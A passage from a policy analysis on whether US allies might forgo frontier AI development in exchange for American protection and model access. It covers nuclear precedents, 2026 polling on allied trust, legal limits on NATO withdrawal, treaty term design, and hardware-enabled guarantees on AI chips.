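South Korea's nuclear power stations are the closest parallel to an ally's use of American AI. South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant partly to protect its access to civilian technology, which it wanted more urgently. A modern ally might similarly give up frontier training to protect its supply of chips and models. Lanoszka's emphasis on technological dependence therefore favours the view that Washington could persuade allies to forgo frontier AI even if they had little trust in its security commitments.

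A security guarantee is a weaker substitute for frontier AI than for nuclear weapons. An American nuclear guarantee offered an ally the main thing it wanted from a bomb, which was to deter an attack. The same guarantee would replace only the military benefits of frontier AI. An ally would still want the scientific, commercial and administrative benefits, which it could get through access to American models. The model restriction of June 2026 is therefore a closer equivalent to Nixon's troop withdrawal than any of the recent troop cuts in Europe are.

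Commercial incentives differ greatly between nuclear weapons and frontier AI. Nuclear weapons have no civilian market, and a country can run reactors without making bombs. Its nuclear industry may even prefer restraint. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that nuclear energy programmes create political obstacles to weapons. An AI company has an interest in opposing restraint, because it wins customers by training more capable models.

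Private ownership also makes the decision harder to carry out. Park could cancel the reprocessing plant because his government was buying it. An allied government that wanted to stop a company such as Mistral or Cohere would need a law, and the company could move its training abroad. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, lists the dominant role of private industry among the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology, along with the speed of AI progress and the absence of an event like Hiroshima that would create agreement about the danger.

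AI also poses a different problem for inspectors, because a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, while a reprocessing plant is a large building that handles radioactive material. Schemes such as Belfield's would therefore monitor advanced chips. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that with this approach, checking an AI agreement could be about as hard as checking past nuclear ones, if governments prepare the methods early. But chips give off no radiation, and controls on them would do nothing about a model whose weights had already leaked.

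An ally that gives up the bomb can also change its mind later and still get most of the benefit. Vipin Narang says no state has built a credible nuclear capability less than five years after deciding to, and that an arsenal able to survive an attack usually takes a decade or more. That delay is dangerous because an enemy could strike before the arsenal is ready. But a simple bomb can deter an invader even decades after other countries have built better ones, so a country that waits until 2040 would still gain a useful deterrent.

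A frontier AI model loses its advantage much faster than a nuclear weapon does. A model that finds software flaws is less useful once defenders have used a better one to fix them. An ally that stopped its AI programme and restarted it several years later would therefore gain less than a country that built nuclear weapons late, so it would need more confidence in the American offer before agreeing to stop.

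Washington would also have less time to respond if an ally changed its mind about forgoing frontier AI. The US spent about a year getting Park to cancel an unbuilt plant, but the chips Noetra plans to use could reach Belfield's limit in weeks.

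## Whether distrust over NATO and tariffs spreads to AI

When South Korea lost confidence in American defence in the 1970s, it looked for another way to defend itself. An ally that forgoes frontier AI would depend on Washington for both defence and access to American models. Disputes over tariffs or Greenland would make an ally less willing to accept that dependence only if they reduced its confidence that Washington would provide either one. A government that resents American tariffs might still count on American troops, and even if it doubted the troops, it might still expect American software to keep working.

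### How far confidence has fallen

*Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports a survey that the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) commissioned in 15 European countries. Polling companies interviewed 19,481 adults, nearly all of them online, between 30 April and 19 May 2026. Each country's sample had at least 1,000 people, and margins of error were about 2 to 4.5 percentage points. In an earlier round, published as ECFR's *The European archipelago*, pollsters asked people to pick the phrase that best described what the United States was to the EU.

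In May 2026, 11% of respondents called the United States an "ally", down from 16% in November 2025 and 22% in November 2024. Half called it a "necessary partner", and a quarter called it a rival or an adversary. Two of the 15 countries surveyed, Austria and Switzerland, have no alliance with Washington, but that hardly explains the fall.

Majorities in all 15 countries thought the United States would not support them if they came under attack. According to the German broadcaster DW, most people in every country except Bulgaria expected relations to improve after Trump leaves office. Only 29% wanted to replace NATO with a purely European organisation, about as many as opposed the idea.

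The Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, ran a wider survey in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May. It found that 47% of people called the United States a reliable partner and 50% an unreliable one, while 23% trusted Trump's leadership, according to Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026). The share who called the United States reliable fell sharply in some close allies between 2022 and 2026. In Canada it fell from 83% to 35%, as the British newspaper Morning Star (2026) reports. It fell from 83% to 39% in Germany, from 62% to 27% in France and from 82% to 49% in Britain. The 2022 figures were a high point, since Washington was then leading the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

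Australians distinguish more sharply between American conduct and American protection. In the Lowy Institute's survey of 2,013 Australian adults from 2 to 15 March, only 31% trusted the United States to act responsibly in the world, down from 56% two years before (Lyons-Jones 2026, *Poll 2026*). But 63% thought it would defend Australia against a military attack, and 73% called the relationship important to Australia's security.

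Two 2026 surveys of South Koreans had rather different results. The Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 people from 7 to 11 February, found that 59.1% were confident the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend their country, up from 48.9% in 2025. *How South Koreans view their relationship with the U.S.* (Gubbala and DeSilver, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,045 people from 3 March to 4 April, in which 45% had a favourable view of the United States, down from 61% a year earlier, and 57% called it a reliable partner, down from 83% in 2022. The war with Iran began on 28 February, between the two surveys, and may explain part of the difference.

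Japanese survey results depend heavily on the question. In the *UTokyo ROLES Survey* (Goroku, Iida and colleagues, 2026), most of the 2,146 people questioned online from 9 to 12 February thought the United States was likely to intervene if China, Russia or North Korea attacked Japan. In a postal survey of 1,899 people by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun in early 2025, 15% said the United States would genuinely protect Japan in an emergency and 77% said it would not, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Reports*. Ryall writes in the South China Morning Post that more than 40% had been confident in earlier Asahi polls. People may well expect American forces to join a war without expecting them to keep Japan safe.

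The table sets the three kinds of trust side by side, where pollsters asked about them.

| Country | Trump | The United States | Defence against attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 European countries | – | 11% call it an ally | Majorities in all 15 expect no American support |
| Canada | – | 35% call it reliable | – |
| Australia | 21% have confidence in him | 31% trust it to act responsibly | 63% expect American defence |
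| South Korea | 2.9 out of 10 | 5.9 out of 10; 57% call it reliable | 59% expect nuclear defence if needed |
| Japan | – | About half see it as a threat | Most think American intervention likely |

In Australia and South Korea, people with a low opinion of the US president often still expect the United States to defend them. The same may have been true in Japan in 2025, when more than half of the public had no confidence in Trump, according to NHPR's *Majorities in key U.S. allies have no confidence in Trump's global leadership* (2025). Europeans seem to have lost confidence in the president, the United States and its commitment to defend them.

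Pew Research Center's *In Trump's second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* compares 23 countries and finds that where confidence in the president is low, opinion of the United States now tends to be low too, more consistently than before. This makes distrust of the president harder to separate from distrust of the country. If the president is the cause, opinion could recover after he leaves. South Korean approval of the United States rose from 59% in 2020 to 76% in 2021, when Joe Biden replaced Trump.

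### Voters and officials

Officials, not voters, would negotiate an agreement on AI, and they know things that voters don't, such as how closely their country's armed forces plan with those of the United States. In 2003 only 46% of South Koreans had a favourable view of the United States, but their government still sent troops to support it in Iraq. In 2026, 85% disapproved of Trump's handling of tariffs, yet South Korea's parliament approved the trade deal he had demanded.

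Evidence about what officials think is mostly indirect. OPB's *Fallout from the Iran war may include a NATO where the U.S. is no longer its leader* (2026) reports that Mark Carney told European leaders in May 2026 that Canada wanted deeper relations with "reliable partners". It also quotes a claim that during the Greenland dispute NATO did military planning "against a potential contingency involving the United States". If that is right, alliance officials took the threat more seriously than their polite public statements implied. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Shortcomings of US Transactionalism* describes European governments as having quietly begun to reduce their dependence on American systems.

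Yet doubt about American protection does not always reduce demand for it. Lawfare reported that in a 2025 poll by the Institute for Global Affairs, many British, French and German respondents questioned the United States' reliability, but most still thought it important that the country take the main responsibility for international security. Poland, Romania and the Baltic states competed for American troops despite similar doubts.

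Public opinion would matter more if an AI agreement needed a parliamentary vote. A finance minister can sign an unpopular tariff deal and defend it by pointing to the exporters it saves. A law passed at Washington's request to stop a company such as Mistral from training larger models would be harder to defend.

### The dispute over reputation

International relations scholars disagree about whether a state that breaks one promise damages its others. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press, one of the two scholars who call the American nuclear umbrella broken, argues that leaders judge a threat by whether the other state currently has the power to carry it out and cares enough about the issue to accept the consequences. Press studied how leaders assessed their opponents in the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin from 1958 to 1961 and over Cuba in 1962. Nikita Khrushchev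 let several of his own deadlines over Berlin pass, but American and British officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear power grew.

By this reasoning, Denmark can learn little from a tariff on its goods about whether the United States would fight Russia. It should look instead at American forces in Europe and at how much Washington would lose if Russia won.

Other scholars think past conduct matters a great deal. In a 2015 statistical study of international disputes, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They also argued that leaders partly infer another state's interests from its past actions. An official who talks only about American interests may therefore have formed their view of those interests by watching how Washington behaved.

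RAND's *How to Deliver on NATO 3.0* (2026) argues that territorial demands, tariffs, interference in allies' domestic politics and the war with Iran have together weakened the perception of shared interests. If so, even a government that reasons as Press describes would lower its estimate of American protection. It would treat the tariffs as evidence that Washington no longer regards a prosperous Europe as good for the United States.

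George Downs and Michael Jones proposed in 2002 that a state has several reputations, one for each type of agreement. A government that breaks an environmental treaty because compliance became expensive has not shown that it would break a military one, where it has different things to gain and lose. On this view, trade partners would expect more tariffs, while users of American AI would look mainly at the restriction of June 2026.

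Most of this research concerns threats between enemies, but Iain Henry, a political scientist in Australia, has studied what allies conclude from the way the United States treats other allies. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, when China attacked small islands held by the government on Taiwan, several American allies feared that Washington would be too loyal to Taiwan and drag them into a war with China. Henry concludes that allies want a partner that will defend them without pulling them into other countries' wars, rather than one that stands by everyone unconditionally.

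The Japanese survey supports Henry's argument. When Goroku and colleagues asked people to pick up to three imminent threats to Japan's security, 37.8% chose being dragged into other countries' wars, slightly more than the 34.7% who chose an attack on Japan. Spain, which closed its airspace to American aircraft in the Iran war, seems to have had a similar worry. Henry's argument may also explain why the June order caused so much resentment. Britain would probably have welcomed a ban on Chinese users of Anthropic's models, but objected because the order treated British users the same way.

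Allies also have a simpler reason to expect a quarrel in one field to cause trouble in another, since Trump links the fields himself. When he ordered the Pentagon to scale back annual joint exercises with South Korea in the summer of 2026, he cited the country's apparent reluctance to help against Iran, according to Gubbala and DeSilver. President Lee Jae Myung responded by renewing his call for military independence from the United States. Officials in Seoul might therefore wonder whether a future dispute over steel could affect access to AI models.

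### What repeated polls and older cases show

Repeated polls can show roughly whether trade disputes make allies expect less protection. Between the Lowy Institute's 2025 and 2026 surveys, Trump put a 10% tariff on Australian goods and the Pentagon spent half a year reviewing the submarine agreement. The share of Australians who trusted the United States to act responsibly fell from 36% to 31%. The share who expected it to defend them stayed at 63%, but seven points fewer called the relationship important to their security.

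The share expecting the United States to defend Australia was higher in 2022, at 76%. Part of the fall since then may come from a change in the question's wording. Lowy asked in 2022 whether the United States would help if Australia were "under threat", and now asks about an attack by another country's military.

More surprisingly, South Korean confidence in American nuclear defence rose ten points between Asan's 2025 survey and the one it conducted two weeks after Trump's tariff threat of January 2026, while Trump's own rating fell from 3.29 to 2.91 out of 10. In Japan, trust in American military intervention had stayed roughly stable since Goroku and colleagues began their surveys in August 2024, before the tariffs.

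None of these comparisons has a control group, and other events could have hidden the harm from tariffs. In November 2025, for instance, Washington restated its nuclear commitment to South Korea as part of a trade and defence package. But if distrust spread easily from trade to defence, expectations of American protection should have clearly fallen in at least one of the three countries, and they did not. In Europe, trade disputes coincided with troop cuts and a threat to Danish territory, so Europeans had direct reasons to doubt American protection.

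Rebuilding trust may not make allies more willing to forgo AI, since an ally could believe every American assurance about AI and still want a national model. Asan's survey found a similar pattern with nuclear weapons in South Korea. Support for them rose to 80%, from 76.2% in Asan Institute (2025), while confidence in American protection was also rising, so many people evidently want both. A smaller majority still supported nuclear weapons when the question mentioned international sanctions (63%) or the withdrawal of American troops (52.2%).

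Older cases show what governments did rather than what the public told pollsters. RAND's *Balancing Act* (2025) covers West Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan in the 1960s and 1970s, when Washington withdrew some forces and sought better relations with Moscow and Beijing. RAND's *How Allies Have Responded to Past U.S. Retrenchment* (2025) finds that the four allies tended to spend more on defence, work more closely with regional partners and moderate their foreign policy goals. They stayed aligned with the United States, though South Korea started its nuclear programme.

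This period also included a serious trade quarrel. In August 1971 President Nixon put a 10% surcharge on imports, partly to make Japan and West Germany raise the value of their currencies. Neither country left its alliance or built nuclear weapons. But the surcharge lasted only four months, and both countries saw the Soviet Union as a greater danger than American trade policy.

### RAND's forecasts for four allies

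In October 2026 RAND published the most detailed recent forecast of how allies would respond to a further American pullback. It covers France, Germany, Poland and Britain separately, and assumes that the United States keeps its formal NATO commitments. Its scenarios vary the size and speed of troop withdrawals, as well as American tariffs and policy towards Russia.

| American policy | Likely allied response |
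|---|---|
| Gradual, coordinated withdrawal | Try to preserve remaining security and economic ties |
| Large, rapid, uncoordinated withdrawal | Buy fewer American weapons and cooperate more within Europe |
| New tariffs or export controls | Reduce economic and technological dependence faster |
| A settlement with Russia that neglects European security | Put European partners first, share less intelligence and rely less on American arms |
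| Rewards and punishments for individual allies | Concessions from Poland, Britain and perhaps Germany, fewer from France |

The researchers do not expect any of the four to align with Russia or China on security, no matter how the United States withdraws. Britain and Poland might even take a harder line on China if they thought this would help keep American forces in Europe. Forethought's suggestion that allies threaten to trade with China for frontier AI therefore looks implausible for these countries, at least as long as the treaty survives.

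RAND thinks distrust would spread furthest when American actions suggest that the United States and its allies want different things. If Washington courted Moscow while the war in Ukraine continued, allies might withhold intelligence for fear that the United States would pass it to Russia, and Poland would worry most. If the United States withdrew rapidly, allies would conclude that it didn't care about their safety and so couldn't be relied on for weapons. Buyers of fighter jets and missiles need spare parts and software from the supplier for years after the sale, and buyers of AI models also remain dependent on their supplier.

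Export controls are the most relevant item for AI, because Washington used one to cut off access to Anthropic's models in June. By RAND's reasoning, such a control should make allies try harder to reduce their technological dependence, even if no US troops leave Europe. The allies' response only partly fits that reasoning. Britain first lobbied to regain access, and the EU hesitated for months before calling for faster work on its own models.

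The last row of the table suggests that bargaining with allies one by one could work, since Poland and Britain might buy American arms to keep a favoured place in Washington. Defense Priorities' *Achieving burden-sharing* (2025) distinguishes conditionality, meaning threats to abandon allies unless they do more for their own defence, from actual cuts in protection. Washington could try conditionality for AI too, making protection depend on restraint. Britain has no frontier developer, so it would give up less than France, where Mistral is based and where RAND expects least interest in such deals. An American offer might therefore appeal most to allies whose restraint would do least to limit frontier AI development.

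RAND warns that favouring some allies could undermine cooperation among the rest. That would hurt American defence planning, since NATO 3.0 depends on Europeans fighting together. But weaker cooperation might suit Washington in AI, because several allies would have to pool their money and chips to come near the frontier.

These are expert forecasts about hypothetical policies, and the researchers could be wrong about how a particular prime minister would react. The forecasts also cover arms, trade, intelligence and technology in general, rather than AI specifically. A government that buys fewer American missiles might still agree to limit its own AI.

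### How much a spread to AI would matter

Doubts about US defence commitments would make an offer of protection less valuable even if they never spread to AI. In the earlier invented example, the ally with a fairly reliable patron valued the extra protection at 40 and model access at 18.

Suppose American conduct lowers an ally's estimate of its protection from 90% to 60% if it accepts, but leaves the estimate at 50% if it refuses. The extra protection from accepting is then worth 10 instead of 40. If half of the lost confidence also spreads to AI, the chance that access lasts falls from 90% to 75%, and access is worth 15 instead of 18. The direct loss of 30 in protection is ten times the loss of 3 from distrust spreading to AI.

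If the offer instead consists mainly of model access, a troop cut in Germany hurts it only by the 3 points of distrust that spread to AI, while a second restriction like the one in June could easily do more harm. Washington could keep such an offer credible by treating allied users of AI well even during a quarrel over defence spending, which would mean not using model access as leverage.

### Evidence that would settle the question

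A survey experiment on allied officials would be the best test. Researchers would ask each official whether to accept an American offer of protection and model access in return for a limit on training. They would randomly vary whether the United States was described as having suddenly withdrawn troops or kept them in place and, separately, whether it had cut off access to its models for several weeks or kept them available.

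If distrust spreads, officials who read about the troop withdrawal should expect AI access to be less secure, even when their version says access has never failed. If it does not spread, only reading about the earlier cutoff should change that expectation. The researchers should also ask how likely Washington would be to defend an ally that refused the offer, because the offer's value depends on how much better off the ally would be if it accepted.

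Such a survey would need many more officials than usually respond. To detect a difference between 50% and 40% acceptance four times out of five, researchers would need about 385 people in each of two groups. With 110 respondents, the number in the earlier survey on nuclear weapons, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 26 points or more. Asking each official about several versions, as that survey did, would help, though people may then adjust their answers to look consistent.

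Researchers would also have to separate distrust of Washington from fear of AI. In the Lowy survey, 64% of Australians said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, up 12 points since 2024. An official who shares that view might accept a limit on training no matter what the United States offered.

The Pentagon's review of forces in Europe could provide a real-world test. If some allies lose troops in 2027 and others don't, researchers could compare how much each group then spends on American AI and on its own models. But Washington will not choose those allies at random, and the ones it punishes may already be the most determined to build their own models.

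## Whether Washington could make a promise that outlasts one president

Trump's term ends in January 2029. An ally that distrusted only him could wait and accept an American offer from his successor. But that successor will also leave office, and a United States made much stronger by AI might need its allies less, whoever is president.

### Power shifts and type shifts

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two obstacles. The power shift problem is that consequences that restrain a state today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that a state's aims change, because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can get it.

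The paper does not cover allies, so applying it to them is an inference. Allies mostly fear being abandoned or cut off, and Washington would gain less by abandoning an ally such as Norway than by dominating a rival, so a smaller penalty might deter it from breaking its promise. But Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may need reassurance only until it catches up. An ally that forgoes frontier AI has agreed not to catch up, so the promise to it might have to last longer.

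A power shift could undo a promise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that abandoning an ally would save the United States 10 units in defence costs but lose it 30 units' worth of bases, trade and chip supplies. A president who weighed only those sums would keep the promise. If AI later let the country make its own chips and fight without foreign bases, the loss might fall to 5, and the same president would have reason to abandon the ally.

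For the type shift, suppose the administration in each four-year term has an independent 80% chance of honouring a promise (this figure is also invented). The chance that the promise is honoured for three terms in a row is 0.8³, or about 51%. For an 80% chance over all twelve years, the chance in each term would need to be about 93%.

In Patell and Guest's model, an adversary tolerates a growing American advantage only if the chance that the United States turns aggressive is small enough compared with the cost of a war to prevent it. An ally's alternative is to keep its own AI programme rather than go to war. Let K be the cost of keeping that programme, L the ally's loss if Washington breaks its promise after the programme has closed, and p the chance that it does. The ally should accept only if:

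$$p \le \frac{K}{L}$$

With K at 20 and L at 100, the ally can tolerate up to a 20% chance of betrayal. In the example, the chance of betrayal is just within that limit for one term, but it rises to 49% over three terms, so the promise fails the test.

History suggests that an 80% chance of surviving each presidential term is too pessimistic for the North Atlantic Treaty. Every president since Harry Truman has kept the treaty in force, though at 80% per term it would have had only about a 1.4% chance of surviving the 19 terms from 1949 to 2025. But throughout that time the United States wanted allies against the Soviet Union, and later against China. The treaty's survival through changes of president is therefore only weak evidence that the United States would keep its commitments if it no longer needed allies' help.

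### Five ways to make a promise stick

Patell and Guest sort the possible remedies by what a state gives up and when. The table's examples about allies are additions to their scheme.

| Remedy | What Washington pays | Allied example | Who could undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A penalty, only if it breaks its word | Treaty approved by the Senate | The president, if the courts allow it | A year for NATO |
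| Sunk cost | A price at the start, whatever it does later | New base for US forces | The president, within limits from Congress | Weeks or months |
| Installment cost | A price over time, whatever it does | Yearly deliveries of chips | The president or Congress | By the next delivery |
| Reducible cost | A deposit it recovers by keeping its word | Model weights or data centres on allied soil | Washington can stop updates, but the host keeps the hardware | Updates at once |
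| Foreclosure guarantee | The option of breaking its word | Limits built into chips | No state alone, if the design works | Probably years |

Patell and Guest argue that sunk and installment costs prove little by themselves. A state that intends to exploit its advantage will incur them too, since it has even more to gain by looking trustworthy until it is strong enough to do so. Tying hands and reducible costs can work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain. A penalty that large would restrain a hostile successor as well as the president who made the promise, but a smaller one works only while the right person is in office.

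A base for US forces fits two of these categories. The money spent building it can't be recovered whether the troops stay or leave, so it gives a later president no reason to keep them there. The troops stationed there tie a president's hands, but only until a president orders them home, as Trump did with 5,000 in Germany.

Staged transfers are weaker than true installment costs because Washington can cancel the next delivery. Stafford and Trager's model predicts that Washington would cancel once the ally was too far behind to catch up. Staging still limits the damage if the ally also gives up its programme gradually. An ally that closed a quarter of its programme after each delivery would have three-quarters left if the second delivery never came.

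As an example of a reducible cost, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control. The United States could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. If AI had made the United States much richer, this deposit would have to be very large to matter, and a strong enough United States might take it back by force. Europe already holds something like a deposit, since American companies own many of the data centres there, but no agreement entitles a European government to seize them.

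Seized chips could run open models, but not the newest American ones unless the weights were stored with them. An ally that held a copy of the weights could keep using the model after a cutoff, but the copy would become outdated within months, and Washington would worry about theft. Trump's opposition to American data centres abroad is an obstacle to both arrangements.

### Who can take the United States out of NATO

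A treaty approved by the Senate is among the firmest promises the United States can make, but the Constitution does not say who can end one. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan. Members of Congress sued, and a district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. The D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). The Supreme Court then threw out the case without settling the question, and the treaty ended at the start of 1980.

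In 2023, Congress tried to rule out a similar exit from NATO. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* forbids a president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also bars spending on a withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty*. Marco Rubio, one of the law's two lead sponsors, is now Trump's secretary of state. During the Iran war, he said Washington would have to re-examine its relations with NATO, Arab News reported.

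It is uncertain whether the law would bind a president. In a 2020 opinion, the Justice Department claimed that only the president can decide to leave a treaty and that Congress cannot restrict this power. That year Trump withdrew the US from the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a law required. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) finds no court decision that settles the matter and concludes that both sides would have arguments. The question matters in practice because Trump said in April 2026 that he was strongly considering leaving NATO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO* (2026).

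Anyone challenging a withdrawal from NATO would also have to persuade a court to hear the case. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarises a private discussion among lawyers, academics and congressional staff about who could show that withdrawal harmed them in particular. The possible plaintiffs they identified included Americans who work directly for NATO (perhaps fewer than 100 people), defence contractors, and the state of Virginia, where a university and a city appear to have NATO contracts. Congress might also sue, but it dropped a clause on authorising such a lawsuit from the final law.

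The challengers would have a good argument if they got that far. *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, predicts that much would depend on a 1952 Supreme Court case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Under that precedent, a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and the 2023 law makes that will clear.

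The treaty requires a year's notice of withdrawal, and the American law adds 180 days, though several participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the administration would respect the extra time. A later president might try to reverse a withdrawal by declaring that it had never been valid, but nobody has tested this.

### What a president could do without leaving

The 2023 law still lets a president reduce an ally's protection without leaving the alliance. Article 5 lets each member decide how to respond, so a president could answer an attack with supplies and a statement of support. The Brookings participants noted that the treaty requires members to do so little that an administration could obey a court order to stay and still badly weaken the alliance. One participant reported that European governments worry less about a formal exit than about Washington leaving key posts empty,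 blocking exercises, or preventing Europeans from responding to a Russian attack.

Congress has protected troop levels less firmly than NATO membership. The Pentagon can go below 76,000 troops in Europe without a vote in Congress once it certifies that it has consulted NATO allies and submits assessments of the effect on US security, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The assessments must cover whether a smaller American role could lead to nuclear proliferation, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported. The restriction on cuts in South Korea also ends without a vote, 60 days after a similar certification, according to the Asia News Network's *US Senate approves defence bill reinforcing 28,500-troop baseline in Korea*.

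These limits also expire unless Congress renews them. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) notes that the European limit applied only to money for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September. In July the House passed a 2027 defence bill that would also close a loophole in the limit for South Korea, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported. The earlier limit covered only money authorised by the defence act itself, so the Pentagon could have used other funds to bring troops home.

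An ally could ask for a separate treaty linking its restraint on AI to American protection. The treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so about 13 Republicans would have to support it even if every Democrat did. The administration accepts that a Senate vote has some value, since it pledged to submit any security guarantees for Ukraine for ratification, according to the Atlantic Council's *Your expert guide to the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. To protect access to models as well, Congress would need to restrict the power that the commerce secretary used in June.

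### Time limits and exit terms

An ally might also reduce its risk by promising less. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a limit on computing power for training should end. Finke imagines NATO's members and China as the signatories, so the limit would bind the United States too. An agreement that restrained only allies would raise some of the same questions.

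Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, such as better safeguards against misuse. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could leave early with four months' notice, citing extraordinary events.

A shorter promise gives Washington less time to break it. If the promise has an 80% chance of surviving each presidential term, an invented figure, and the risk is spread evenly over the years, it has a 76% chance of lasting five years and a 68% chance of lasting seven, compared with 51% for twelve. Five years still includes at least one inauguration. The ally would also have to maintain enough of its programme to resume training afterwards.

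The notice period matters for the same reason. Finke chose four months partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. That would suit the United States, which would still have its engineers and suppliers. An ally that needed two years to rebuild would spend 20 months with neither American help nor a programme of its own.

Unequal notice periods would be fairer. Washington could promise two years' notice before it ended protection or access, while the ally could leave with four months' notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, also required two years' notice. American negotiators might object that the ally could then leave whenever it liked, but it would lose the benefits if it did.

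An exit clause based on extraordinary events gives less security, because the state that wants to leave decides what counts as extraordinary. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing terrorists and hostile states that the Soviet-era treaty had not anticipated. A future president could cite a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Even without such an event, a change of president can reverse a commitment. The United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and then moved to leave again.

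The parties could instead agree in advance that the ally's limit would lapse automatically if Washington cut off access to its models or withdrew a set number of troops. Patell and Guest mention a similar device in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The trigger would need careful drafting, because a clause that applied only after 30 days without access would not have covered the 19-day shutdown of Fable 5.

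### Guarantees built into chips

Patell and Guest's strongest remedy is to make the promise impossible to break. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had been computing, or block any computation that broke agreed rules.

They suggest two guarantees that bear on an ally's security. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leading state would keep its AI lead but show that it was not developing technology to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not deploying new offensive weapons that threatened them. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, it would limit its lead or share its best models.

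Aarne and Petrie say that protecting nuclear deterrents would also help countries under another state's nuclear umbrella, but this is only partly true for American allies. Japan relies on American weapons, and a chip that kept them effective would not make a president more willing to use them to defend Japan. Forethought's proposals for kill switches and for AI built to respect sovereignty more directly address the danger that the United States itself might pose.

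Shared models would help an ally more. An American developer could place its model on protected chips in, say, Germany. German users could run it privately without being able to copy the weights, and Washington could not take the model back. In principle, this would address both American fears of theft and German fears of a cutoff.

The chips could also follow rules that no state could rewrite alone. In the design Aarne and Petrie outline, all the main participating governments would have to sign any change, and each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months. A majority could renew the existing rules, so a president could not block the system by withholding a signature. This protection requires that several other governments have a vote, because a two-party deal with Germany would have no majority without Washington. Certain approved models could also stay usable permanently.

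Much of this remains unproven. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop. Commercial security chips are probably not secure enough for rival governments to trust, and engineers know less about proving that a casing resists tampering than about checking software. Some of the rules may also be impossible to enforce with a chip, which might not be able to detect whether the drone it controls is carrying parcels or bombs.

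Inspectors could also miss sabotage. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one in every thousand finished chips, which they calculate would have a 63% chance of exposing a batch with 1,000 compromised chips. By the same method, the chance falls to about 10% if 100 chips are compromised, and stealing a model might require only one compromised chip.

Even a perfect design would leave Washington some ways to break its promise. A country that can make its own chips could gradually replace the protected ones, although others would have time to notice. A president could also stop sending new models, and the German copy would soon fall behind. The technology might make an ally's existing access hard to revoke, but it could not guarantee that the ally would get the next model or that American troops would defend it.
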